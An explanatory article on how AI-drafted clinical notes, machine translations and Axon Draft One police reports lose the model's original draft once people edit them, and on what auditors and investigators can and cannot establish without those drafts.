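# What is lost when human edits replace a model's original output

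## What happens to a model's draft when someone edits it?

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and writing tools, now write first versions of many documents that a person then corrects. Translators correct machine translations (a practice called post-editing), doctors correct visit notes generated from audio of the appointment, and police officers correct reports generated from body-camera audio. In each case two texts exist, at least for a while. The draft is the model's output before anyone edits it. The final version is the text that a person approved, signed, sent or published, whether or not that person changed the draft. Organisations keep the final version because it is the document they wanted, but what happens to the draft varies widely and depends mostly on the software.

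### From the conversation to the saved note

Medical notes are a convenient example because researchers have studied them closely. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how software called an ambient scribe drafts them. A microphone picks up the conversation, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript and estimates who was speaking. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about the format. Each stage works only from the output of the one before it, so a misheard word can pass into the draft. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology, reports that some products may also give the model material from the patient's existing record. The clinician then reads, edits and approves the draft.

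Suppose a model's draft for one patient reads, "Continue Keppra one pump BID for epilepsy. Follow up in three months." BID means twice a day, and "one pump" is not a usable dose. The doctor corrects the dose and makes the diagnosis more precise: "Continue Keppra 500 mg BID for refractory focal epilepsy. Follow up in three months." The note is invented, but both corrections are among the examples in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared drafts with final versions at the University of California, Irvine. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated draft errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. An improper medication dose is one of the examples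 at level 4.

The doctor now saves the note. If the draft and the final version occupy the same text field, saving overwrites the draft and "one pump" is gone. Drafts are also lost in much of the translation business. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports that publishers typically discard the raw machine output and publish the post-edit.

Sometimes the draft survives as an earlier version of the signed note. The AI scribes at Irvine ran inside the hospital's record system, and Guo and colleagues could compare AI-generated sections with their finalised counterparts because the archive held every pair from late September 2024 to early August 2025. The draft may also survive only temporarily. Soni explains in *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe*, a vendor's help page, that the company deletes the note and transcript from its live system and its encrypted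 backups after 21 days on the free plan, and after 30, 60 or 90 days on paid plans.

With other products, the doctor has to copy the draft from the scribe's window and paste it into the record system. According to O'Kane and colleagues, most of the six scribes compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) worked this way. If the doctor pastes the draft before correcting it, the draft and the final version sit in different systems with nothing to link them. Correcting it in the scribe's window may overwrite the draft before anything is copied; one clinician in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) would never transfer a full note without editing it first. Once the window closes, the draft may be gone. The digital-rights group EFF reported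 in July 2025 that this happens with Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports, although Axon states in a document about another use of the drafts that the originals remain in their source systems.

The material the model worked from is often deleted soon as well. UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026) reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot keeps them for up to 90. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) points out that no common standard governs how commercial scribes handle any of this.

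### Recording and measuring the change

A complete record of one correction, called an edit triple, has three parts: the input the model received, its draft and the final version. For the Keppra note, the input would be the transcript, the formatting instructions and anything the software fetched from the patient's chart. Translation researchers have collected triples for years. Berger and colleagues trained on 7,000 English-to-German and 9,290 English-to-Russian triples, each with a source sentence, a machine translation and a post-edit.

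A program can compare the draft with the final version and produce a diff, a list of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Guo and colleagues ran a word-level diff on 314 pairs of note sections and found 1,804 changes: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. The diff for the Keppra note only replaces "one pump" with "500 mg" and inserts "refractory focal" before "epilepsy". If a diff records the words that the editor removed, a program can reverse it to rebuild the draft from the final version.

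Edit distance reduces the diff to a number. In its simplest form, it is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. Here, the editor replaced "one" with "500" and "pump" with "mg" and added two words, so the distance is 4. The final version has 14 words, not counting punctuation, so the distance is about 29% of its length.

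The scribe vendor in the Davis pilot used this same ratio, subtracting it from 1 to get the share of the note "retained". Among the 960 notes with individual figures, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. The pilot produced 7,545 notes, but technical problems on the vendor's side kept Taylor and colleagues from getting individual figures for the rest, so even a one-number summary of an edit can be lost.

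Translators use a variant called translation edit rate, or TER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) defined in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

A reference translation is a correct version to compare against, and if there are several, TER counts the edits needed to reach the closest one. TER treats punctuation marks as words, so the Keppra note, with its two full stops, scores 4/16, or 25%. It also allows shifts, which move a run of words of any length to another place and count as one edit. If the doctor had only moved the follow-up sentence to the top of the draft, plain edit distance would count five deletions and five insertions (again ignoring punctuation), while TER would count one edit. Finding the best possible set of shifts takes too much computation, so the program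 repeatedly picks the shift that most reduces the number of remaining edits, then works out the rest exactly.

When a machine translation is compared with an independently written reference, harmless differences count as errors. Snover and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a Saudi denial of a newspaper story, which has a translation edit rate (TER) of 31% although it is fluent and lacks only the word "American". They proposed human-targeted TER, in which a person edits the machine's output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and TER is then calculated against that corrected text. In their test, the average fell from 49.6 to 33.5 edits per hundred words.

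Comparing a stored draft with its edited version gives much the same measurement, and ordinary work already produces both texts. The results differ somewhat because Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to change as little as possible, while a working editor also makes changes for taste or house style. Results also vary widely between jobs. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, the test sets had a TER of 36.4% for German and 17.4% for Russian, and editors had left 6.4% of the German training examples unchanged, compared with 56.7% of the Russian ones.

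None of these numbers measures how much an edit changes a note's meaning. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus". Changing "Continue" to "Stop" is one substitution, as is changing "right arm" to "R arm", one of the edits in the Irvine study.

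### What the final version can and cannot reveal

If only the signed Keppra note survives, a reader learns that the doctor approved 500 mg twice a day. If the transcript survives too, the reader can check whether the conversation supports that dose and look for mistakes still in the note. But the reader can't tell what the model drafted, because different drafts could have led to the same signed note. The model may have produced the right dose, which the doctor left alone, or it may have written "one pump" or no dose at all, and the doctor supplied the figure.

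Partial records are of limited help. If a log shows that the doctor edited the note at 4:15 p.m., a reader knows that something changed. With a stored edit rate of 29%, the reader also knows roughly how much, but still can't tell whether the doctor changed the dose or the follow-up date.

Guo and colleagues had both texts but not the audio or the clinicians' own explanations, and they say they cannot determine why anyone made a given edit. They also did not independently verify that the drafts were wrong or that the corrections were right. Keeping the model's input with the draft and the edited version can help explain some edits. If the transcript also has "one pump", the speech recognition is probably at fault; if it has "500 milligrams", the language model introduced the error. The transcript would also show whether anybody said "refractory focal" during the visit or whether the doctor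 added it from knowledge of the patient. Even with the transcript, the doctor's reasons may remain a guess.

### Why running the model again does not restore the draft

Running the same model again on the same input usually won't recover a lost draft. A language model builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, two runs on the same transcript can produce different notes. If a model gets the Keppra dose wrong in one run out of fifty, a single rerun will show a correct dose 98% of the time, even if the draft the doctor saw had the wrong one.

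Operators can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests this by running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open model, Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

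The output can vary because computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ. One user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's response length varied by up to 9,000 tokens depending on the number and type of processors and the batch size, again with the model always taking the most probable token.

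A model can be made to repeat its output exactly. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant low-level routines with ones that add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 runs came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of the fixed-order system took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. But exact repetition requires control of the model, the software and the machines, and a clinic that buys a scribe as a service doesn't control any of them.

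The clinic may no longer have the same model to run, because vendors update their models and withdraw old ones. Taylor and colleagues recommend continued monitoring partly because the underlying algorithm may change. Output can differ considerably between systems. O´Kane and colleagues cite a finding that only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes working on the same encounter. Those scribes were competing products, and successive versions of one product may well agree more closely.

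A rerun may also lack the original input. The recording and transcript may be past their deletion date, and the formatting instructions may have changed. If the software drew on the patient's chart, a rerun next month would use a chart that includes the corrected note. The model could then produce "500 mg" only because the doctor had already entered it there.

If the original input and model are still available, running the model on that input a few hundred times would give a fair estimate of how often it makes this particular mistake, but would not establish what was on the doctor's screen that afternoon.

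### Uses and costs of a kept draft

Organisations have three main uses for a stored draft. Auditors can compare it with the final version to count and classify the model's errors, investigators can consult it when something has gone wrong, and developers can train a model on it, since Berger and colleagues describe a post-edit as also a judgement of what was erroneous in the machine's version. Keeping drafts also creates privacy risks, legal exposure and storage costs. A draft medical note is one more copy of a patient's health information, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) raises the concern that the material behind it may include remarks about relatives and friends who never agreed to a recording. Kuhn warns that drafts, transcripts and metadata which a vendor or health system retains outside the clinical record can become relevant in litigation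 or regulatory review. Someone must also pay to store the files, secure them and delete them on time.

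## What can an auditor learn from drafts that final versions cannot show?

Suppose a hospital checks its signed notes against recordings of the visits and finds that 3% contain an error. That rate depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often doctors notice them, and the hospital can't separate the two using the signed notes alone.

Call the share of drafts with an error m, and the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers put right c. The share of final versions with an error, e, is then:

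e = m(1 − c) + a

Here a stands for notes that were fine until a reviewer introduced an error. If a is zero, two very different hospitals can both arrive at 3%:

| | Drafts with an error (m) | Share of those caught (c) | Drafts corrected (m × c) | Final versions with an error (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12% | 75% | 9% | 3% |
| Hospital B | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

Both hospitals have a 3% error rate in their final versions, but if they stopped reviewing drafts, errors would rise to 12% at Hospital A and only 4% at Hospital B. Hospital A would gain most from a better model. Hospital B already has a fairly good one, but its doctors let three out of four faulty drafts through, so it might do better to give them more time or training. An administrator who sees only the final error rate can't tell which of these changes a hospital needs.

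An auditor who compares each stored draft with its final version would find that reviewers corrected errors in 9% of notes at Hospital A and 1% at Hospital B. Reviewers missed errors in another 3% of notes at each hospital, so 12% of drafts at Hospital A and 4% at Hospital B contained errors, and reviewers corrected 75% and 25% of those drafts, respectively. The auditor still has to check some final versions against the recordings, because errors that reviewers missed appear in both texts.

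The draft also helps show where a mistake came from. Suppose the signed Keppra note has a dose of 50 mg, although the doctor said 500 on the recording. If the draft also has 50 mg, the software made the error, but if it has 500 mg, the doctor introduced the error while editing.

Rerunning the model on a sample of old recordings, where that is still possible, would let an auditor estimate m without stored drafts, but would give only an average for c. To learn which doctors catch errors, or which kinds of error they catch, the auditor needs the drafts those doctors saw.

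### A study with every version

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), whose researchers had all the texts the formula requires. They studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers also transcribed each recording themselves, replaying it at different speeds, and compared all three versions with their transcript.

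An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note, and so affect the patient's care. In one example, the software wrote the heart drug verapamil instead of Rapamune, which prevents organ rejection. At least one such error appeared in 138 of the raw texts (63.6%), in 32 of the texts that transcriptionists had corrected (14.7%) and in 17 of the signed notes (7.8%).

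The number of faulty notes fell by 121, and transcriptionists account for 106 of that drop. They cleared about 77% of the faulty notes they received, and doctors cleared about 47% of theirs. O'Kane and colleagues don't mention the transcriptionists, so the figures look more reassuring than they should to a doctor who reviews an AI scribe's draft alone. But the 47% probably understates what doctors could do with a raw draft, because the transcriptionists had already removed the errors that were easiest to spot.

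These figures are also net, because reviewers add some errors while removing others. Zhou and colleagues, for example, have a category for spelling mistakes that transcriptionists introduced, such as "hom" for "him".

The software in this study is now a decade old, and it transcribed dictation, whereas an AI scribe composes a note from a conversation, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current products. But the comparison required the earlier versions. With only the signed notes and the recordings, the researchers could have found the 7.8% but not who made the corrections.

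### What people change

Drafts can also show which parts of a note need the most correction. In the Irvine study, Guo and colleagues examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They divided the changes in the 314 pairs of note sections into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of whole sentences that contains a change. Eight coders gave each unit one or more of 11 labels.

Orders for tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and to style or tone (7.2%) were much less common. In one note, the draft diagnosis was dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. The clinician changed this to a suspected drug eruption, in line with a negative blood test. An auditor who had only the final version would have no reason to think that the model had proposed a different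 disease.

The coders often disagreed about the labels. Guo and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa over all 28 pairs of coders was 0.568, which is usually called moderate, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but the small gap between medication and diagnoses is still weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between clinical content and style is too large for such disagreements to explain.

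None of these percentages is an error rate. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the 27.3% is a share of edits, not the share of drafts that had a medication wrong. To find that share, an auditor would also need to obtain and check the unedited drafts.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) makes a larger comparison, of 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences from the drafts, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939. The final versions contain no trace of the dropped sentences, which average more than three per section. The inserted sentences remain, but nothing marks them as the clinician's, so a reader can't tell what the model had left out.

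The choice of which pairs of drafts and final versions to analyse can also hide a lot. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counsellors can ask an AI "copilot" to draft a reply and then send, edit or reject it. Between March and October 2025, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages. The edit analysis covers 27,778 of them. It excludes messages for which the counsellor rejected the suggestion and those with only trivial changes, defined as a BLEU score above 0.9. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1.

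The paper's 70.5% figure must include rejected suggestions as well as barely edited ones, because the 27,778 messages in the analysis are the other 29.5% of the total. The paper gives the figure right after mentioning the barely edited messages, so a reader could easily take it as the share of suggestions that counsellors sent more or less unchanged. Because it combines drafts that counsellors rejected with drafts they sent untouched, which are opposite judgments, it can't show how often the copilot's drafts were good enough to send.

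The edits themselves are more informative. A language model sorted them into types, and Pham and colleagues checked a random subset by hand. Counsellors removed a question in 55.0% of the edited messages and an expression of empathy in 33.5%, while they added empathy in only 7.5%. Someone reading only the sent messages would see few questions and could not tell that the copilot kept asking them. It is less clear whether the questions were a fault, because some counsellors cut early questions to build rapport and let the client lead, but others valued them.

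Even a record that someone used a draft doesn't show how much of it they kept. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on a 16-week trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages to patients and started 529 of them (58%) from the AI's draft. A log of button clicks would show only this. By comparing the texts, the researchers found that only 227 of those 529 replies, about a quarter of all messages sent, used more than 10% of the suggested wording.

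### Corrections and preferences

An auditor who uses edits to measure m has to know which of them corrected an error, because many did not. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, most of them frequent users of the scribe. Protecting the accuracy of the record came up in 17 interviews, sometimes for serious reasons, as when a draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. But 25 clinicians talked about coding, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 about making the note more professional or quicker to read.

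One doctor had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case the patient did turn out to have it. When a doctor makes this edit to a model's draft, the draft may have recorded exactly what the doctor told the patient, even though the edit looks like a corrected diagnosis when the two texts are compared.

*Editing with AI*, a 2025 study, gives a rough idea of the proportions for a different kind of text. Doctors edited AI-generated answers to patients' questions, and the researchers sorted 84 of their corrections into categories that could overlap. Only 27 corrections dealt with wrong or ambiguous content, while 63 deleted redundant detail and 43 added something that was missing or specific to the patient. Some of the additions must have repaired real omissions, so probably more than 27 of the corrections fixed an error, though well short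 of all 84.

A high edit rate may also reflect the reviewers more than the drafts. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed messages to patients after simulated consultations, some written by an AI system called g-AMIE and others by human clinicians. The reviewers saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the AI's messages, compared with 58.3% of those by other physicians and 45% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They therefore found fault with the clinicians' messages about as often as with the AI's.

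It's unclear whether the edits in this experiment helped. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans. This doesn't rule out a small benefit. Many of the edits shortened the text, which may be worth doing even if the diagnosis doesn't change.

Knowing that a draft came from a machine could also affect how people edit it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites an experiment on German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. If working editors share this preference, they may change an AI draft that they would have accepted from a colleague.

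Finally, an edit can make a text worse. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that classifies clinicians' edits to hospital discharge summaries. According to these instructions, an edit may introduce a new error, add information that the patient's earlier notes don't support, or be purely stylistic. An auditor who wants to count corrections must therefore also check at least a sample of the edits against the recording or the chart.

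### Drafts that nobody changed

When a doctor signs a draft without editing it, the draft may have been correct, or the doctor may not have read it. The draft and the final version are identical in either case.

An auditor can't tell from a record of edits whether the notes that doctors left unchanged were free of errors. In the pilot at Davis, doctors left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a review of 356 notes from the pilot found 94.7% free of significant errors. If the unchanged notes had such errors at the same 5.3% rate, about eight of the 143 went into patients' records with a significant error. The number could be zero if the doctors left them unchanged because they had read them carefully and found nothing wrong.

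Differences between doctors are just as hard to interpret. Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this depends on the specialty. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). A physician who changes 1.9% may see patients with simple complaints, may not care about style, or may not be reading the notes. The low figure is a good reason to check some of that physician's notes against the recordings, but poor evidence of carelessness.

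Some evidence suggests that light editing can accompany thorough review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They did not report significant time savings, and the paper's explanation is that they were responsible for the reports and so had to verify everything. This shows only that the combination is possible, since there were just three physicians and they knew they were taking part in a study.

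Occasionally an auditor can tell from the final version alone that nobody read it properly. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank marked with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found such marks in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. An AI draft rarely contains this kind of warning, because a language model writes fluent text whether or not the content is right.

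Time stamps are of limited help. In the same study, the median time between a transcript's return to the doctor and the doctor's signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes. Nearly all of that was presumably waiting, and the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

The main worry is automation bias, which *Accepted with Minor Revisions* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output, often to save mental effort. It can lead people to accept false output or overlook a problem the system didn't flag. Lee, an emergency physician, illustrates this in the talk *AI in Clinical Practice* with a doctor who signs a note in five seconds between patients. O'Kane and colleagues expect the problem to grow as drafts improve, since a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. A Medical Economics (2026) commentary on the Davis pilot makes a similar point,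 that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is almost always right.

In the formula, this means m and c may be linked. A hospital that replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors would expect e to halve. If doctors respond by reading less carefully, e will fall by less and could even rise. For example, if m is 12% and c is 75%, e is 3%. If m then falls to 6% and c to 40%, e rises to 3.6%.

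### Edit rates over time

A hospital might try to detect this by watching its edit rate. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, lists automation bias among the things the hospital's monitoring platform is meant to track, and asks in the same presentation whether editing behaviour is changing over time. On this question she points to a 2026 conference poster by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, which has separate panels for the history of the patient's illness and for the assessment and plan. Separating them makes sense, since the history mostly reports what the patient said, while the assessment and plan contain the doctor's own reasoning. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's version of the assessment and plan, because writing that section herself is part of how she thinks through a case.

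But a falling edit rate is ambiguous in the same way as a low one. Suppose doctors at Hospital A used to correct errors in 9% of drafts, and a year later they correct errors in only 3%. The model may have improved, so that only 4% of drafts contain an error and doctors still catch 75% of those. Then 1% of final versions contain an error. Or the model may be no better, with errors still in 12% of drafts, and doctors may now catch only 25% of them. Then 9% of final versions contain an error, three times as many as before.

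Neither drafts nor final versions solve the problem alone. The hospital can distinguish the two cases by checking a random sample of final versions against the recordings every few months. If the edit rate and the errors in the sample both fall, the model has probably improved. If the edit rate falls but errors rise, people are probably reading less carefully.

Other things can also change the edit rate. Doctors may learn to say important details aloud so that the scribe picks them up, or they may give up on correcting its style. Yazdany also reports that the average progress note has grown by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. If doctors make the same number of changes in a longer note, the percentage edited falls even though their review hasn't changed.

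### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

Hospitals often learn about errors from the people who use the software. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient safety risks from AI scribes*, studied the patient safety issues that clinicians at a large American hospital system raised in their feedback on an AI scribe. Such reports can quickly identify dangerous kinds of mistake, but they can't be used to estimate c, because clinicians can only report errors they have noticed.

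Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. Kuhn cites a simulation with five ambient scribes in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors, and explains that a missing symptom or examination finding is easy to overlook. Comparing the draft with the final version reveals an omission only if the doctor noticed it and added the missing information. Otherwise, an auditor needs the recording to find it.

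*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* includes this in a broader objection to relying on clinicians' review. It argues that being formally responsible for a note is different from having effective control over the risk, since clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully produce and for omissions that aren't apparent from reading the note.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes for emergency patients. Researchers found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each produced a final note from the draft containing the invention. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. The resulting catch rate of 83% is based on a single error.

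It is also hard to decide whether the six omissions count as errors. The researchers checked the notes that the same physicians had written by hand for these cases, and 21 of 36 left out the same item. They concluded that the missing details probably weren't critical to safety. An auditor who counted all six omissions as errors would get a much higher m than one who counted only omissions of details that a careful doctor would include.

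Rare errors also make c hard to measure. If 4% of drafts are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 faulty ones. If reviewers corrected three of these, the estimate for c is 25%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 50%. A hospital doesn't have to keep every draft to estimate c, but it needs a sample large enough to contain a reasonable number of errors.

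A tester who plants errors in a text knows exactly how many there are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each AI review system found. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

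These reviewers were machines, so the figures can't stand in for the catch rate of doctors or translators. The method would work for people too. A hospital could give clinicians recordings of invented visits along with drafts that contain known errors, and then see what they sign. If it used real visits instead, it would have to intercept the notes before they reached a patient's record. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same would be true of errors planted in clinical drafts. Clinicians who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they do at the end of an ordinary day, so the result would probably be an upper limit for c.

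For ordinary work, O'Kane and colleagues recommend that clinics log errors that survived the clinician's review and audit both edited and unedited notes for serious transcription mistakes. Both recommendations require someone to go back to the recording, and even that doesn't find every error. In the study of dictated notes, two annotators independently marked errors in 33 texts using the audio transcript. Together they found 329 errors, but both annotators marked only 171 of them. Most of the others were minor changes to everyday words, although 32 involved clinical information.

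## What can investigators establish if the draft is gone?

An auditor can estimate an error rate from a sample of drafts, but an investigator has to explain one particular document, often months after someone signed it. A sample that leaves out that document's draft is no use to the investigator. Police reports are a good test of how much this matters, because a lawyer may ask an officer in court where a single sentence came from.

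### How Draft One produces a report

Axon sells body cameras to police departments, and its Draft One software writes a first version of the officer's report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes after the recording ends, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words.

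The officer can then add details by typing or speaking, and the software suggests points to cover. A language model combines these details with the transcript. If the agency also uses Axon's records software, the model receives whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. An Axon manager told Police Magazine that the model also gets instructions on turning a transcript into a police narrative, and that its "creativity is turned down to zero", which probably refers to the temperature setting.

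The model can't see the video. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft has a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. The officer inserts the draft into an editor, corrects it and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Agencies can change this default wording. The officer then submits the report or copies the text into another company's records system.

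### What EFF found in 2025

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. If a report contained a false statement, no record would show whether the officer or the software had written it, leaving only the officer's memory as evidence. EFF points out that departments can punish officers severely for dishonesty but may be more lenient if an officer blames the AI. The missing draft could also hurt an honest officer, who could not prove that the software made the mistake.

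The audit logs that EFF obtained showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but little more. Some departments couldn't tell which reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, didn't require a disclosure line in these reports and told EFF they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires the line in every such report, so it was able to find more than 3,000 by searching for the words "draft one".

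Axon had already explained its decision publicly. At a roundtable about Draft One, a senior product manager said that the product did not store the original draft, "by design". Axon stored the report only in its own records system, if the officer submitted it there. If the officer pasted it into another system instead, Axon's copy disappeared when the browser tab closed. The manager wanted to spare police and prosecutors "more disclosure headaches" and avoid "extra copies floating around". A colleague added that nobody requires an officer using a word processor to save every version.

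EFF replied that a word processor records one person's writing, while a Draft One report combines the work of a company's software and an officer, so it could count as two records. This is a good answer when the dispute is about who wrote a sentence. The officer wrote every version of a typed report, so losing the early ones doesn't create the same doubt about authorship.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an "edit analysis" for agencies in a voluntary programme, in which a language model compares the draft with the submitted report to find out how accurate the drafts are. Both texts must therefore have existed together long enough to be compared. Axon keeps summaries of the edits, with personal details removed, for up to seven years. One example is "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." Many such summaries might help Axon improve its software, but a single summary would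 be of little use in court because it omits the exact words and doesn't identify the case.

Published evaluations can also leave out the unedited draft. For a double-blind study, Axon selected 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that they had written with Draft One. Officers had already edited the Draft One narratives, so the comparison can't show how good the software's own text was.

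### What Axon stores now

Axon's customers soon needed a different arrangement, partly because California's SB 524 requires police to keep the first draft, according to EFF. In October 2025, a California police department told KVPR (2025) that it was working with its vendor on a way to store first drafts. Axon scheduled a new feature for December 2025, which the May 2026 edition of its guide describes under the heading "Original AI-generated draft retention report".

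Axon leaves draft retention off by default so that no agency starts storing drafts before it has updated its policies. Once an administrator turns it on, the software keeps the model's text as the officer saw it before inserting it into the editor, but not the versions the officer produces while editing. Authorised users can search for drafts by officer, recording or report and download them as a plain text file with some metadata. The feature is available only in the United States.

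How long the draft survives depends on which Axon product the agency uses:

| Product and setting | When the software deletes the draft |
|---|---|
| Axon Evidence, with drafts tied to the evidence schedule | When the agency has deleted every recording used for the draft |
| Axon Evidence, with drafts not tied to the schedule | Never |
| Axon Records | When the agency expunges the report |
| Axon Standards | Never |

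If an agency sets drafts to follow its evidence retention schedule, the software deletes each draft along with the last of its recordings, even if the report remains on file. Axon advises agencies not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings. Axon Records also deletes the whole draft when an agency partly seals an incident and redacts the narrative, so anyone who wants to keep the draft must download it first.

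The stored draft is also only part of what an investigator would want. Axon does not store the details that an officer types or speaks before the software generates the draft, and its log records only that the officer added some. An officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, or discard the draft and try again, and the guide does not make clear whether the earlier versions are kept.

Draft One's logs have improved since EFF's investigation. An agency can now produce one report of Draft One use across all its officers, and the logs now record when the software finishes a draft and when someone downloads or deletes one. EFF's main finding is out of date for agencies that have turned retention on, but it still applies to agencies that have left it off and to reports from before the feature existed.

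More departments are adopting such tools, but prosecutors remain wary. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, reports that a small but growing number of officers in the state use them and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. Two months later, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, also warned police, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026).

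### The officer who became a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-written report in which an officer turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel said in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The story spread in January through articles such as Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

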